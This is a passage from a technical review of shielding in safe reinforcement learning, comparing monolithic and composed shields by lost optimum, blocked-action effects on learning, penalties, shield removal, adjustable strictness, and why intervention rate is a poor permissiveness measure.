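The two right-of-way shields are equally permissive, but only the one that gives agent 1 right of way keeps the optimum. With that shield, the gap is 7 − 9 = −2, all of it due to easier learning. With right of way for agent 2, the gap is 7, which understates the lost optimum of 10 because the agents under the monolithic shield had not finished learning.

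Longer training usually shrinks the second bracketed term but cannot change the first. Koenighofer and colleagues point out in their survey that an environment combined with a fixed shield is again a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one. Several agents that learn independently have no such guarantee. If a system is small enough to synthesize both shields, one can compute the optimal return under each by dynamic programming and subtract the measured return to get the learning error.

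The inequality between the optima assumes that the agent sees everything the shield uses. Suppose an agent earns a point for pressing the button that matches a lamp it cannot see, and both buttons are safe. Under the most permissive shield, it can average at most half a point per step. A stricter shield that uses the lamp's state to allow only the matching button raises this to a full point. The higher returns of the split shield in the position-only momentum task may have a similar cause.

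### Learning inside a precomputed multi-strategy

An early study came close to measuring the lost optimum directly. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, considered a robot that knows how its environment behaves but learns what each action costs only by taking it. The robot may reach a bad state with at most a given probability, so there is generally no most permissive multi-strategy to learn in. Their method repeats four steps:

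1. Compute a safe multi-strategy and add actions until no more fit.
2. Let the robot learn the cheapest policy inside it with Q-learning.
3. Compute a lower bound on the cost by finding the cheapest policy for the whole model, safe or not, with the costs learned so far.
4. Stop if the best policy found is cheap enough or matches the lower bound. Otherwise, exclude the policies already considered and compute a new multi-strategy.

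The table compares the lowest cost of any safe policy with the lowest cost found after one multi-strategy and after the last one reported.

| Task | Lowest safe cost | After one | After the last | Number tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a janitor | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 2 |
| Following a line, shorter | 716.0 | 717.1 | 716.5 | 13 |
| Following a line, longer | 966.0 | 968.2 | 966.7 | 8 |
| Explorer, smaller map | 54.5 | 113.3 | 57.3 | 3 |
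| Explorer, larger map | 72.9 | 163.1 | 78.2 | 7 |

If Q-learning found the best policy inside each multi-strategy, the differences from the second column are lost optimum. This loss is negligible in the first three tasks. The explorer, which must not travel far without radio contact, incurs more than twice the necessary cost inside the first multi-strategy, even though no more actions could safely be added to it. A split shield can therefore have a large lost optimum even when it is "maximally permissive".

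The lower bound in step 3 could be useful for composed shields because it does not require the monolithic shield. No safe policy can do better than the best policy that ignores safety. In the janitor task, that policy has a cost of at least 84, so the robot's cost of 88.6 is at most 4.6 above the safe optimum. For the explorer, the bound is below 1, because a robot that never uses its radio consumes almost no energy. The bound is therefore uninformative when unsafe behaviour greatly lowers the cost, which is also when a shield is most needed.

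Junges and colleagues also noticed that highly permissive multi-strategies often left few states reachable, and concluded that a measure of permissiveness should count only reachable states.

### How blocked actions change learning

A stricter shield leaves fewer actions to try. Suppose at most one of ten agents may drive, and the team earns a reward only when agent 1 does. A central learner that tries the 11 safe joint actions at random has a 61% probability of finding the rewarded one within ten tries. A rectangular shield that lets only agent 1 drive leaves two joint actions, which raises the probability to 99.9%. Under the other nine rectangular shields, each of which lets a different agent drive, the probability is zero. With ten tries, a rectangular shield is therefore better only if the designer's probability of picking the right agent is above about 61%. With 50 tries, that probability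 would have to be above 99%. Restriction helps most when training is short and the designer already knows much about the reward.

*Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) describes shields that block unsafe actions and also actions that the designer knows cannot belong to an optimal policy. For a pole balanced on a cart, for example, the shield forbids pushing the cart away from the side to which the pole is falling. The shielded agent learned this task in 200 episodes, while an unshielded one had not learned it after 500. In the video game FlappyBird, the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750. Compositional synthesis ignores the reward, so the safe actions it blocks can include ones that an optimal policy needs.

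A shield can also speed up learning by making episodes longer. Carr and colleagues note that this helps when rewards are rare, since an agent that survives longer has more chances to find a reward. Most of this benefit comes from blocking fatal actions, which the monolithic shield also blocks.

A single blocked action can cut off a large region. Suppose two rooms of 10 × 10 cells are joined by a door, the agent has four safe moves in every cell, and a composed shield blocks the one move that leads through the door. The shield still keeps an average of 99.9% of the safe actions, but the agent can no longer reach half of the states. If the reward is in the second room, the agent cannot earn any of it.

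*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict shields narrowed exploration. The agent knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. A model estimates the probabilities during training, and the shield changes with the estimates. In one environment, an ant has to walk around a predator. With two of the shields computed from estimates, the ant reached its goal along a few narrow paths, and with a third it hardly left the starting area. A shield computed from the true probabilities let it explore much more freely around its route.

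Such a shield can stay too strict because the agent collects no data about places it cannot enter. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it moved randomly, which it did on 5% of all steps. When they limited these random moves to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. A shield with an absolute guarantee cannot allow such exceptions, because without the monolithic shield nobody can tell which actions it blocks unnecessarily.

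### Replaced actions and penalties

Post-shielding changes the data the agent learns from. Suppose an agent has five actions, and the shield allows "stay" and one move but replaces the other three with "stay". If the agent explores by proposing actions uniformly at random, it stays four times out of five. With pre-shielding, it would choose between the two allowed actions and stay only half the time. Each additional action that a post-shield blocks makes the agent stay more often. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest instead substituting an action similar to the proposed one, or the agent's second choice.

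When a shield replaces an unsafe action, one of the two options that Alshiekh and colleagues suggest is to credit the replacement's reward to the rejected action. This makes the two actions look equally good. Politowicz and colleagues tested Alshiekh and colleagues' method and blame this crediting for its poor results. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of crediting, however, because the method's safety rule for the pole ignored the cart's position, which could also end an episode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions, learn from the executed action.

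Correct crediting may not be enough when the shield intervenes often. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safe controller took over whenever the learned policy became dangerous, and the critic's error grew during training until learning became unstable. The paper attributes this to sudden jumps in the data between the policy's behaviour and the safe controller's. This explanation is plausible, but a plot of the training error cannot confirm it. If the explanation is right, a composed shield that intervenes more often would cause more of these jumps.

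Penalties for rejected proposals can teach an agent to avoid them, but they can also drive it away from regions where the shield blocks many actions. Suppose an agent makes random proposals in 5% of steps, the shield blocks two of its five actions in some region, and each rejection carries a 10-point penalty. The agent then loses an average of 0.05 · 0.4 · 10 = 0.2 points per step there, even if its intended actions are all allowed. A learning algorithm that includes the random moves in its value estimates will steer the agent away from the region. If the shield is composed, many of the actions blocked there may have been harmless. Q-learning avoids this problem because it values a state by its best available action. If a neural network estimates the values, however, a penalty in one state can also lower the estimated value of the same action in similar states where the shield allows it.

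### What happens when the shield is removed

A shielded agent may never learn to avoid danger, because the shield does it for the agent. Politowicz and colleagues describe agents that used a shield as a "crutch". In their driving task, one such agent let the car drift close to the edge of the road.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this dependence in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or make the other snake crash. The shield computes the risk of a near-term collision and blocks directions that are too dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with a strict shield (threshold 0.01), with the same strict shield plus a reward of −100 for every blocked action, and with a permissive shield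 (threshold 0.5) plus the same penalty.

During training, all the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one. When the agent was rewarded mainly for eating apples, the permissive shield with penalties did slightly better than the strict one. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was the slightest risk, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

The next table covers a more reckless agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake. Könighofer and colleagues tested each final policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

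| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies perform about equally well, since differences of up to 19 wins in 1,000 games can easily arise by chance. With the shield off, the policy trained without one is clearly the best. Its lead of 94 wins over the next policy is more than five standard errors, although the standard error accounts only for luck in the games, not in training.

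Penalties reduced the agents' dependence on the shield but did not remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that agents have trouble learning from penalties because they punish an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent experiences the collision itself. Of the penalized agents, the one with the stricter shield won more games after the shield was removed, so a stricter shield does not necessarily make an agent more dependent.

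Given these results, tests without a shield are unsuitable for comparing monolithic and composed shields. Such tests measure how much the agent learned about danger, not how much return it can earn within each shield's limits.

### Varying the strictness of one shield

If an experiment varies the strictness of a single shield, composition cannot be the cause of any difference. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced a shield with an adjustable parameter δ between 0 and 1. It allows an action a in state s when

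δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

If the safest action has a risk of 2%, δ = 0.5 allows risks of up to 4% and δ = 0.1 allows up to 20%. The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and blocks nothing at δ = 0. Jansen and colleagues also proposed lowering δ whenever the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards.

Their experiments did not compare values of δ. In the game Pac-Man, they compared a shield with no shield over 300 training episodes. The shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, and from 1% to 7% in a larger maze with three ghosts. In a simulated warehouse, they varied the number of crossings near the exit at which the shield was active. The average score rose from −186 with no shielded crossings to −27.6 with two and 420 with eight. A collision lost 500 points and ended the episode, so the extra restrictions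 mostly prevented heavily penalized mistakes. The experiments therefore show the benefit of blocking unsafe actions, but they don't measure how much blocking actions unnecessarily reduces performance.

The survey by Koenighofer and colleagues compares three shield thresholds for the drone in its wind example, which has to deliver a package. The shield limits the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With either non-zero limit, the drone could fly between two buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. The 0% limit ruled out this route, which was the best one, so the drone had to fly all the way around and its final reward was lower.

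Such comparisons now take little extra computation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a Python library that computes the risk of every action once and can then derive a shield for any threshold from the stored values.

Brorholt and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence, using adaptive shields. Their shield normally allows an action if the agent can still keep the estimated risk of a violation over the next h steps at or below 5%. A larger h generally makes the shield stricter, because the estimate covers dangers further ahead. If no action meets the 5% limit, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe. The table shows the final policy's average reward over 100 repetitions, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets.

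| Lookahead h | Gravity | Crossroads | Sinkholes | Antlion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 (47.1%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 48.50 (3.3%) | 6.42 (3.1%) |
| 25 | 22.16 (21.5%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 56.31 (3.7%) | 5.71 (4.2%) |
| 75 | 13.55 (6.9%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 56.35 (3.7%) | 4.39 (4.4%) |
| 100 | 8.27 (4.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 57.05 (3.7%) | 5.27 (4.4%) |
| 200 | 1.24 (1.5%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 57.18 (3.6%) | 5.33 (3.1%) |

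In the gravity environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. In crossroads, it chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In both environments, a stricter shield lowers the reward and the share of unsafe episodes. Much of the lost reward therefore comes from preventing unsafe behavior, and the agent would lose it under the monolithic shield too. Crossroads also shows that the effect can be abrupt, occurring when the shield becomes strict enough to block the dangerous road.

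In sinkholes, where the agent has to reach goals without falling into holes, the reward rises by 18% between the shortest and longest lookahead, while the share of unsafe episodes hardly changes. If the stricter shields allow only policies that the others also allow, this rise must come from a smaller learning error. That condition may not hold exactly, because each run estimates its own model. The rise is also small compared with the effect of updating the shield more often, which is a separate setting. With h at 100, updating it every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the reward from 57 to 85. The goals are far apart, so the reward depends heavily on which one the agent happens to find. In antlion, the environment with the ant and the predator, the reward first falls and then partly recovers as the lookahead grows.

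Another comparison from the same study comes closer to permissiveness loss, because it keeps the rule, the 5% threshold and the lookahead of 100 steps the same. In gravity, agents behind the shield computed from the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% unsafe episodes. Agents behind the estimated shield earned 8.27, with 4.0% unsafe episodes. The estimated shield is computed using worst-case assumptions about actions with little data, and this caution reduced reward by more than half while barely improving safety. The cause is a coarse model rather than composition, but the experiment shows how much unnecessary blocks can reduce reward.

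Changing a shield during training can itself lower the reward. In three of the five environments, the reward dropped after the first update because the agent had to adapt to a different set of available actions. The same may happen when the bandit of Adalat and colleagues switches contracts, or when the shields of Xiao and colleagues merge and split.

### Why the intervention rate is a poor measure

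Many experiments record how often a shield overrules the agent. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines this intervention rate as

IR = average, over the states the shielded agent visits, of (1 if the shield blocks the proposed action, 0 if not)

The paper treats a high rate of blocked choices as a sign that the agent and the shield do not fit together, which is reasonable. But as measures of permissiveness, both this rate and its complement, the share of choices let through, are limited because they depend on which states the agent visits and which actions it proposes there.

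The table shows how large the effect can be for the cart on its five-cell track. It compares the long-run intervention rates of four agents behind the monolithic shield and behind the composed shield that certifies only cell 0. Both shields replace a blocked command with "wait". In cell 0, "forward" works half the time.

| Agent proposes | Monolithic shield | Composed shield |
|---|---|---|
| Always "wait" | 0% | 0% |
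| Always "forward" | 100% | 100% |
| A random command | 11% | 33% |
| "forward" in cell 0, "back" in cell 1 | 0% | 100% |

The composed shield loses the same actions in every row, but the difference between the two shields' blocking rates ranges from 0 to 100 percentage points. The monolithic shield blocks 11% of the random agent's proposals because the agent spends a third of its time in cell 1 and proposes "forward" there a third of the time. For the agent that always proposes "forward", the two shields have the same rate, although the monolithic one blocks a dangerous command in cell 1 and the composed one blocks a safe command in cell 0.

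The rate also changes during training. If an agent learns not to propose blocked actions, the rate falls to near zero, however strict the shield is. With pre-shielding, the rate is always zero, because the agent chooses only from allowed actions.

Heck and colleagues tested a shield that loosens itself as it observes the agent, while keeping the total risk below a set limit. In their slippery corridor, raising the limit from 5% to 20% increased the share of choices the shield allowed from 2% to 94% for an agent that ignores safety, but only from 13% to 19% for an agent that acts at random. This is partly because the shield adapts to each agent's choices, so the two agents end up with different shields. Neither agent's figures describe how permissive the method is in general.

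The intervention rate would exclude necessary interventions if it counted only proposals that the composed shield blocks and the monolithic one allows. For the agent that always proposes "forward", this corrected rate is 0% with the monolithic shield and 100% with the composed one, as it should be. For the agent that always waits, it is still 0% with both, because it doesn't count lost actions that the agent never proposes.
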